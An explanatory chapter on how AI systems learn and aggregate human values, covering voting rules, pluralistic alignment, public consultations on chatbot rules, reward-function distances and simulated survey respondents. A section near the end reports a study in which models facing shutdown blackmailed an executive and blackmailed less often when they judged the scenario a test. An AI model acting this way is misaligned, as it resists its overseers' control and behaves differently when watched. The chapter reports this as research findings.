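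Adding a near-duplicate answer can change which answer wins. Suppose 52 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the developers then add B′, which is B with a few words changed. The 52 rank the answers A, B, B′, and the other 48 rank them B, B′, A. Under the Borda count, A gets 104 points and B gets 148, so B now wins. Because chatbots often produce several similar answers to a question, Conitzer and colleagues think developers should prefer rules that ignore such clones, such as ranked pairs.

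Raters may also exaggerate. If one rater thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6, the average is 5. By reporting 0, the first rater can pull the average down to 4, closer to the score she wanted. The median is 6 either way. In this narrow setting, nobody gains by misreporting if the median is used, but with three or more options, every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards dishonesty.

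Conitzer and colleagues propose that several people rank the answers to each request, and that developers combine the rankings by a rule they have chosen openly. Alternatively, a model could learn to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, and developers could combine its predictions for a representative sample. The second method is cheaper, but it uses predicted ratings without asking the people they represent, and a model that is wrong about some group would misrepresent that group's views every time. The paper argues for a programme of research and doesn't test either proposal.

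Sometimes a group doesn't need a common decision. Friends who can't agree on a restaurant can split up and go to two. Each resident of the care home could choose a device for her own room, and the residents would then only have to agree on one for the shared lounge. Conitzer and colleagues consider separate AI systems for separate communities, but they note that a national government may need one system for everybody and that systems with opposing goals could come into conflict.

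### Three ways to answer a contested question

A chatbot that gives information can also avoid taking sides. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to reflect disagreement. Suppose a user asks whether care homes should film bedrooms at night, and that 50% of the population would allow it with the resident's consent, 30% would never allow it, and 20% would leave the decision to the staff.

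An *Overton-pluralistic* model gives all the reasonable answers, so it would set out the three positions and the case for each. (The "Overton window" is the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.) A *steerably pluralistic* model adopts a view that someone specifies. If a privacy campaigner asked for help with a speech, it would argue against filming. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as the population does. In a hundred separate conversations, it would recommend consent about fifty times, a ban about thirty times and staff discretion about twenty times.

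These suit different jobs. A researcher who wants to try out a survey on a simulated public needs the third kind, but a manager using it for advice would have a one-in-five chance of hearing that staff may film whenever they like. The overview would serve her better, but somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable. If the range is too wide, the model gives fringe claims the same standing as well-supported ones. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they found that models of the time did this badly. A model steered to answer "as an elderly woman" may produce a stereotype that Grace wouldn't recognise.

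*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested one system in all three roles. For each question, the system picks the six most relevant values from a list of 31, including Schwartz's ten, honour, karma and the southern African idea of ubuntu. It then writes one comment from the standpoint of each value by shifting a model's internal activity in a direction associated with that value. A second model combines the comments into an overview, selects the one that fits a requested view, or turns them into a distribution of answers. On health questions, the system raised the share of relevant values that ChatGPT's overviews covered from 27% to 35%. The best model reached 44%, which is still less than half of the values that the benchmark counted as relevant. Most of the models were several years old, and newer ones may do better.

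In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) identified 29 papers that aimed at one of the three kinds of pluralism and checked the result against data from a specific group of people. Only four of these dealt with overviews, and all four used data from a population as a whole. None tested whether members of a particular minority would find their own views in the overview.

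### Can a model learn the spread of opinion?

Matching a population is the easiest of the three aims to measure, because opinion polls supply the target. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans about spending more on education, 53.8% called it a top priority, 34.0% important, and 8.2% a lower priority, while 3.9% opposed it. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) trained a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, to give each answer to such questions as often as respondents did, then tested whether it had learned anything about questions it wasn't trained on.

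Jo measured the error by how much probability would have to move between answers, and how far along the scale, to match the poll. On unseen questions, the trained model's average error was 0.13. The original model's was 0.22 across the whole dataset, and making its answers more random, by whichever single amount worked best, reduced this to 0.17. Training on one topic also improved results on another for all but one of the pairs of topics Jo tried, though the gains varied. Training on questions about COVID-19 or politics helped a lot with questions about trust in institutions, presumably because the same attitudes influence both.

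The training also made the model worse at multiple-choice tests of general knowledge. Jo trained another copy on *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess the public's most popular answers. That copy got better at general knowledge, but it cut off about one story in three and told jokes without their punchlines. This is a workshop paper about one tiny model, so larger models may not have the same faults. Still, the results give developers a reason to retest everything after such training, including abilities unrelated to opinion.

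A good match to the whole population can also hide large errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size. In the first, 80% choose option A, and in the second, 20% do. A model that swaps these percentages still correctly predicts that half the population chooses A. Jo compared the model only with overall results, so the experiment couldn't have detected such errors.

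### Grouping people by their values

One remedy is to model groups of stakeholders, but age, sex and nationality are poor guides to what an individual values. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) instead groups people by the choices they make. Grace's daughter and a care worker might end up in the same group because both put safety well above privacy.

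Like the related method for individual drivers and firefighters, this one assumes that people agree on what each value means and differ only in the weight they give it. People compare pairs of action sequences, saying which serves each value better and which they prefer overall. The program places each person in the group whose weights best predict that person's preferences, then adjusts the weights and its estimate of what the values mean, and repeats both steps. It also learns a policy for each group and collects opinions on the resulting behaviour.

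More groups will usually fit people better, but in the extreme everyone has her own. The program therefore looks for the lowest value of

(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness)

where representativeness is the average share of people's preferences that their group's weights predict, and conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree. Suppose two groups predict 92% of preferences and disagree with each other on 30% of comparisons. Their score is 0.08/1.30, or 0.062. Splitting one of them raises the accuracy to 93%, but the two halves disagree on only 2%, so the score gets worse, at 0.07/1.02, or 0.069. The program keeps two groups.

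In the *Firefighters* simulation, with 15 agents who had five different sets of weights, the method found four or five groups and predicted 97% of preferences, compared with 92% for an earlier method. With 28 simulated drivers and 14 sets of weights, it found four to six groups and predicted 91% of preferences. It was less good at learning what "comfort" meant to the drivers, matching only 75% of their judgements. As before, the agents' preferences followed the weighted sums that the method assumes.

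Even with an average of 97%, the program could also predict one person badly because nobody shares her priorities. And sorting people into groups only describes their disagreement. If the care home has a privacy group and a safety group, it still has to decide what to do about the lounge.

### A charity that let its stakeholders' models vote

In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues went further and reached decisions. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that feed people. Someone has to choose which organisation gets each donation. A short drive suits the volunteer, but the people in greatest need may live across the city.

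Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff all took part. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in factors such as distance, local poverty and the time since they last received a donation. The researchers used these answers to fit a model of the participant's priorities. Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand, and they chose whichever version represented them better. When a donation arrived, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and the Borda count combined the rankings. The participants also decided how many votes each group should have. They gave the most to the staff, who oversaw the operation, and the fewest to the donors.

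When the researchers ran the algorithm on past donations, it sent more food to poorer areas than the charity's staff had, without making the drives longer. Participants mostly felt that their models represented them. The study was small, and all the groups wanted the food to reach hungry people. They also voted on a decision with a handful of measurable features. A chatbot can receive an unlimited range of requests, so companies that consult the public about a chatbot have instead asked what rules it should follow.

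### Asking the public to write a chatbot's rules

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI should follow. The participants roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how they used Polis, an online platform, to submit short statements and vote on each other's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast an average of 34 votes each, so the average participant voted on only about 3% of the statements. The researchers selected statements with broad support, merged similar ones, rewrote them as principles and trained a model on those principles.

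*Constitutional AI* normally uses principles the company has written. About half of the ideas in the public's version overlapped with Anthropic's, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than one trained in the same way on Anthropic's, on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and religion. The two models were equally good at language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. These results show that public input needn't make a model worse, but not that the consultation itself reduced the bias, because a few experts might have written equally good principles. *C3AI* (2025) adds that researchers had yet to investigate how closely a model trained this way follows individual principles in its constitution.

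The public's model was an experiment and didn't replace Anthropic's commercial one. But in 2024, Anthropic said it had added a principle about disability rights from this exercise to Claude 3's constitution.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the company's existing rules for its models, the Model Spec, with the views of about 1,000 people surveyed in 19 countries. All of them could read English, and a third lived in the United States. Each participant saw between five and twenty requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. The model GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

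The researchers tried two methods of turning these disagreements into new rules. In one, a model proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want the assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting the rest.

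The 80% figure needs some caution. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec is open to interpretation and that the ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences, so that training may explain some of the agreement. The company also didn't ask participants whether the final wording reflected what they meant, and its report doesn't measure how the changes affected a model's behaviour. OpenAI was already exploring public consultation in February 2025, when it described pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms in which the company is investing.

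A different division of labour might suit subjects that require expertise. In *Chain of Alignment* (2024), members of the public agree on the aims for conversations about mental health, and clinicians write the detailed rules for achieving them. A user in distress can say that she wants to feel safe and respected without knowing which replies would help.

### Do minorities lose out?

Averaging threatens minorities, as the Pell Grant example showed. LaCroix argues that commercial pressure makes the threat worse, because companies want a product that behaves consistently. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises a similar worry about Anthropic's consultation, calling it a kind of majority rule.

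Polis sorts voters into groups with similar opinions. The researchers favoured statements with support in every group by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement together. For example, if two groups are the same size, a statement that 60% of each group supports scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A statement supported by 95% of one group and 25% of the other has the same average support, but scores only 0.95 × 0.25 ≈ 0.24.

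This protects a minority from rules it dislikes, but it can't give the minority a rule the majority dislikes. It also removes the hardest questions. The public constitution left out both a statement that put the common good above individual liberty and one that put liberty first. OpenAI likewise concentrated on preferences participants shared and left disagreement to future research. Both consultations therefore dealt with conflict largely by setting it aside, whereas *WeBuildAI* had to settle it each time a donation arrived. The moral graph in the previous section instead relies on people's judgments about which of two values is wiser, but a majority still decides.

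### Does pluralism let in harmful views?

A model that must reflect what people think will repeat any prejudice that many of them hold. Sorensen and colleagues accept this as a limitation of matching a population, and suggest first restricting the answers to a reasonable range. Someone must then decide what counts as reasonable. Judging by popularity would admit any prejudice that is common enough, and a safety rule written by the developer would again leave the decision to a single authority.

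The objection is strongest against a model that gives advice. A simulated survey that left out racist answers would mislead researchers, and a historian may need a faithful account of a view that almost everyone now rejects. An assistant can describe such a view, and say how many people hold it, without acting on it. Developers can therefore allow a wider range of views in descriptions than in advice, but they must still defend the narrower range to people whose opinions fall outside it.

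### Who has the last word?

A critic could reasonably call both companies' exercises market research, because the developer chose whom to ask and how to word the results. OpenAI also chose the requests that participants saw, and says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank higher in the Spec's order of authority.

OpenAI replies that participants judged single answers and had no reason to think about wider effects. For instance, someone might like a persuasive political message written for one voter without considering what would happen if a company sent a million of them. That is a good reason for a review, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI should do it alone. OpenAI has published the participants' responses, so outsiders can at least check whether its proposals follow from them.

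LaCroix would treat disagreement as a governance problem, in which the people affected need a way to contest the developer's decision after it is made. A company could promise in advance to adopt any proposal that reaches a set level of support in every group, or to publish its reasons for refusing. It could also take the final wording back to the participants, which OpenAI says would be needed to establish what they really wanted. The care home can do this more easily than a company with users in every country, because if the manager overrules the residents about the lounge, Grace can ask her why in person.

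## How can anyone tell whether a system has learned people's values?

A group can weigh its members' values fairly only if somebody has recorded those values correctly. This is hard to check because nobody can look up a person's true values and compare them with the system's answer. Researchers rely on four indirect tests, but a system can pass any one of them and still be wrong about a person's values.

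### Four tests of a travel assistant

Suppose Samira visits her company's other offices most weeks, and an assistant has learned her priorities from 200 bookings. She takes the train because she worries about the climate. When no train is running, she takes a coach, and she flies only as a last resort.

The assistant's developers could hide 40 bookings, train it on the other 160 and count how many of the 40 it predicts. This *held-out* test is easy to run, and a program can't pass it by memorising. But the hidden bookings come from the same routes and months as the rest. The train is the fastest way to make these journeys, so a model that represents Samira as caring only about speed would predict them all. The program that wrongly classified 99 days of boring work as enjoyable would also do well on this test.

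A new situation can separate the two explanations. During a rail strike, a model that represents Samira as valuing speed predicts that she will fly, but she takes the coach. Developers can only test the changes they think of, however. As with Bob's smoking, a model could also predict every flight she takes home on Fridays when she is exhausted without showing whether she regards those flights as lapses.

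The developers could show Samira what the assistant has concluded and the bookings behind it, ask whether she agrees, and ask again a few weeks later. However, people sometimes approve poor descriptions of themselves. The woman in the published moral-graph interview accepted a card that left out the condition she had insisted on. The assistant may also have influenced the views Samira uses to judge it.

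Prediction and endorsement both test what the assistant can report about her. To find out whether it acts on what it reports, the developers have to give it a company card and see what it books. It might describe her priorities perfectly and still book a flight instead of a train because its training rewarded low prices. The developers can't tell from a bad booking alone whether the assistant misunderstood her or was pursuing something else, and a good booking is weak evidence if the train was also the cheapest option.

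### Comparing reward functions directly

When a system stores values as a reward function, researchers usually test the function by training a program to maximise it and watching what the program does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that this test can mislead. A correct reward function looks wrong if the program fails to learn its task, and a wrong one looks right if the program never encounters the options that the function scores incorrectly. For example, if Samira prefers the train, then the coach, then the plane, an assistant that wrongly ranks the plane above the coach will still book the train she wants. The error will only show when a strike stops the trains and the assistant books a plane.

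They proposed measuring the distance between two reward functions without training anything. Their measure, EPIC, begins by removing differences that can't affect the best course of action, such as a bonus for entering a kitchen that a later penalty for leaving it exactly cancels. It then takes a large set of possible steps, scores each one with both functions, and calculates the correlation, ρ, between the two sets of scores. The distance is

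D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance D is 0 when the reward functions differ only in scale, 1 when they are exact opposites, and about 0.71 when they are unrelated. Suppose Samira's true rewards are 3 for the train, 2 for the coach and 1 for the plane, and the assistant has learned 3, 1 and 2. The correlation is 0.5, so D is also 0.5. In a month without a strike, the same assistant would predict her bookings with 100% accuracy, because it correctly ranks the train first. Accuracy depends on the options people actually choose, while the distance counts every option the researchers include.

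Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small distance limits the *regret*, meaning the reward a program loses by following the wrong function:

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true rewards and γ is the discount rate. K is larger when the program often takes steps that the comparison rarely included. The limit holds even in untested environments, a guarantee that observing the program can't provide. But the limit is loose, and once D exceeds 0.125, it does not rule out even the largest possible loss.

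In the main experiment, a program had to find its way round a wall to a goal. Two reward functions, one learned from comparisons and one from labelled scores, were within 0.07 of the true function. Programs trained on them did well even after the researchers moved the wall. Two others, learned by a form of inverse reinforcement learning, were 0.57 and 0.78 away, and programs trained on them from scratch did badly. But the programs that had learned alongside these two functions did reasonably well in the original maze, so anyone who watched only those programs would have approved both reward functions.

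The result still depends on which steps the researchers include. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage, which matched the true one except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gave a higher reward than the goal did. When they sampled steps from a program moving at random, the distance between Mirage and the true function was only 0.017. When they mixed in steps from an expert program that got round the wall more often, the distance rose to 0.40. Programs trained on Mirage scored about −29 in the altered maze, compared with −7 for programs trained on the true function.

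A large EPIC distance also doesn't prove that anything will go wrong. *STARC* (2023) describes a family of distances that give both lower and upper bounds on the worst possible regret, so a large distance means that a serious mistake is possible. Skalse and Abate used a distance of this kind in their work on misspecification.

All these measures need a true reward function for comparison, and nobody has Samira's. They are therefore mainly useful for testing learning methods in simulations. When the true function is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing functions learned by different methods, because a result that several methods reach is more likely to be right. But if every method assumes that Samira never acts against her own priorities, they may all make the same mistake.

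### A thousand simulated people

The closest substitute for a right answer about real people is what they say when asked again. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used these repeat answers to score simulations of 1,052 Americans. Each participant spoke for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which followed a script by sociologists about people's life stories and social views. Participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. They also completed a personality test, played games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

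To simulate someone, the researchers put the whole interview transcript in a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. They scored the survey answers like this:

normalised accuracy = share of answers the model matches / share the person repeats

A model's score is the share of a person's answers it matches, divided by the share that person repeats when asked again. If the model matches 68% and the person repeats 80%, the score is 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85. The average score was also 0.85, with 69% of answers matched and 81% repeated. Simulations given only the person's age, gender, race and politics scored 0.71.

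Dividing by consistency is reasonable, since raters and survey respondents often contradict themselves and no model should have to predict random changes. But the resulting score can exceed 1. Suppose a person answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time, at random. She will give the same answer twice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, while a model that always answers "yes" will match her 80% of the time and score 0.80/0.68 = 1.18. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) adds that the 0.85 covers only recorded answers to questionnaires. It doesn't show whether a simulation could pass for the person in conversation or stay accurate as she changes over the years.

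In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues switched to a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and dropped 27 survey questions that more or less repeated questions from the interview. The table gives raw results, with error in the money games measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Error in money games |
|---|---|---|
| Model with demographic details | 60.4% | 0.27 |
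| Model with the interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The participant, two weeks earlier | 79.5% | 0.21 |

The extra information made the model much better at predicting what people would say, but not what they would do with money. Guessing the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, so the simulations were essentially no use for predicting how individuals would behave in these games. They predicted the highest-earning choice too often. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how those values affect their behaviour when something is at stake. A values model built from conversation could have the same limitation.

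The revision also tested whether a simulation represents a particular person. When the model had only a person's demographic details, its answers matched those of a simulation of nobody in particular 75% of the time and the person's own answers 61% of the time. This confirmed a criticism that Peng and colleagues had made in *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* (2026). When the model had the interview and survey answers, the figures were 64% and 73%, so its answers were closer to the person's than to the generic simulation's. Several of the researchers founded or invested in companies that simulate people after they had designed the study and collected the data.

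### Can simulations replace asking people?

The results in Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) are less encouraging. Pew used Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simulated "digital twin" of each respondent. Across nearly 300 questions, the simulated results differed from the real ones by an average of 12 percentage points. The average error was 13.6 points for Democrats and 16.1 for Republicans. Both are larger than the overall error because mistakes about one party partly cancelled mistakes about the other. The average error was also larger for Black adults (15.1 points) than for white adults (12.5).

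The simulated public was also too uniform. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that 98% of the twins thought China benefits more than the United States from their trade, compared with 42% of real adults. Smith's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) found that simulations exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. Members of a group therefore look more like each other, and less like everyone else, than they really are.

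New events caused particular trouble because a twin that has learned someone's past opinions can't reflect later changes in them. According to Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026), approval of President Trump fell from 37% in January to 34% in April, while the simulated figure stayed at 46%.

A system trained specially for the task did better on group differences. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that the system got the direction of these differences right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model that used demographics. On held-out questions from the same families of surveys, about 4.5% of the system's answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. Using the national figure for every group gave an error of 5.6%, so the system removed only about a fifth of that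 error. On new questions, two general-purpose Claude models were more accurate than the specialised system.

Richer information doesn't reliably make simulations fairer either. In Park and colleagues' revision, combining the interview with survey answers narrowed the gap in accuracy between political groups from 7.9 percentage points to 5.2, about the same as the gap in people's own consistency. The interview alone widened the gap between racial groups by 1.8 points, although the 2024 version reported that interviews narrowed it.

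Simulations may still be useful for trying out a questionnaire before real people answer it, because errors at that stage do little harm. They are a poor substitute for consulting the people a decision affects, because they are less accurate for some people than for others, and a developer can't measure the errors without asking real people anyway. Park and colleagues say their results don't establish that simulated answers can or should replace human ones. Pew Research Center also regards asking real people for their views as part of the point of polling, and even an accurate simulation would leave that out. If the care home consulted a simulation of Grace, she would have no chance to correct it.

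### The values an assistant expresses and the ones it acts on

Researchers can also examine the values that appear in an assistant's answers. *Values in the Wild* (2025), an Anthropic study, used a language model to analyse about 700,000 anonymised conversations between users and Claude from one week in February 2025. About 308,000 of them called for more than factual answers, and in these the model identified 3,307 different values in Claude's replies. Helpfulness and professionalism were among the most common, but the mix changed with the subject. Claude tended to emphasise healthy boundaries in relationship advice and accuracy in discussions of disputed history. In 28% of these conversations Claude strongly supported the values users expressed, and in 3% it strongly resisted them.

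This is much better evidence about everyday use than a questionnaire for chatbots. But one of Anthropic's own models did the labelling, and such judgements can be unstable. When Kim and colleagues reworded the instructions for rating how strongly a text expresses a value, the ratings changed by an average of 3.6 points on a scale from −10 to 10. A reply can also express honesty in its wording and still mislead the reader.

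*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compares the values language models state with the actions they choose. The study asked models how far they agreed with various values in settings from 12 countries, then had them choose between actions that did or didn't reflect those values. The choices often didn't match the stated values. However, the models were still only answering questions, not carrying out the actions they picked.

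Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested something closer to real action by giving 16 models control of email accounts in fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical, then went ahead. Telling the models not to harm people made blackmail less common but didn't eliminate it. The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so the rates don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, and newer models may behave differently.

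In a variation on the experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 7% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. A model that behaves well in a test it recognises may therefore not behave well in real use.

### Does understanding values make alignment easier?

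These results bear on a dispute about how much progress language models represent. For years, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, had warned that human values are too complex to write down. In a parable by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, a man wishes for his mother to be far from the centre of a burning building. A genie can grant that wish without keeping her alive, because the wish leaves out most of what he cares about.

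*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) distinguishes producing a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does from making an AI system pursue what that function favours. Barnett argues that MIRI's researchers had expected both to be hard, and that GPT-4 showed the first to be easier than they thought, because anyone could describe an outcome to it and usually get a sensible verdict. He emphasises that people can obtain the model's judgements and use them, whereas a hostile system might understand values just as well but lie about them or say nothing. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that MIRI had expected advanced AI to be unable to understand them.

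MIRI's researchers, as Barnett paraphrases them, reply that the hard part was always getting a system to care. They often say that the genie knows but doesn't care. One of them, Nate Soares, has described most of the problem as pointing a powerful system at any chosen goal at all. Barnett answers that the essay behind the phrase was about a genie that cares too much about a badly written goal and pursues it exactly, which is a failure of specification. He may be right about the essay, but his argument is about what people used to believe, and it doesn't show that a system that can judge outcomes well will act on its judgements.

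Critics have also objected that a function can be good enough to consult but unsafe to maximise. Gabriel gives the same warning about objectives that are almost right, and Mirage is a small example. A model with an average person's moral judgement might approve a few terrible outcomes that nobody had thought to describe. Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, and says the early essays didn't demand it. His reply addresses the historical question of what those essays said, but not the technical objection, since ordinary people don't have powerful machines carrying out their every judgement exactly.

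How serious this is depends on how developers use the function. A year later, Barnett restated his main point as a claim about behaviour. He said that language models usually do what users mean and don't pursue literal instructions to destructive extremes. Everyday experience with assistants supports him, as does the fact that developers can now use models to judge answers against written principles. But developers who train an assistant on a reward model's scores are still maximising an imperfect function.

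Later evidence supports part of each position. Park and colleagues' simulations show that a model can work out much about a person's attitudes from an interview, as Barnett would expect. Pew's results show that a model can have sensible moral judgement in general without knowing what particular groups think now. On the other side, the models that called blackmail unethical and attempted it anyway are direct evidence that a model can state a value without acting on it. GPT-5.2's tendency to adopt a user's mistake on questions it had answered correctly without the notes is a milder example. Neither finding shows that models usually ignore what they know.

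Barnett's argument therefore gives developers a reason to use models' knowledge of values, for example to find what a written goal leaves out. It doesn't give them a reason to skip testing what the models do. Samira's assistant may be able to explain exactly why she avoids planes, but her company would learn more from what the assistant books during a rail strike, when the flight is cheaper and nobody appears to be checking.
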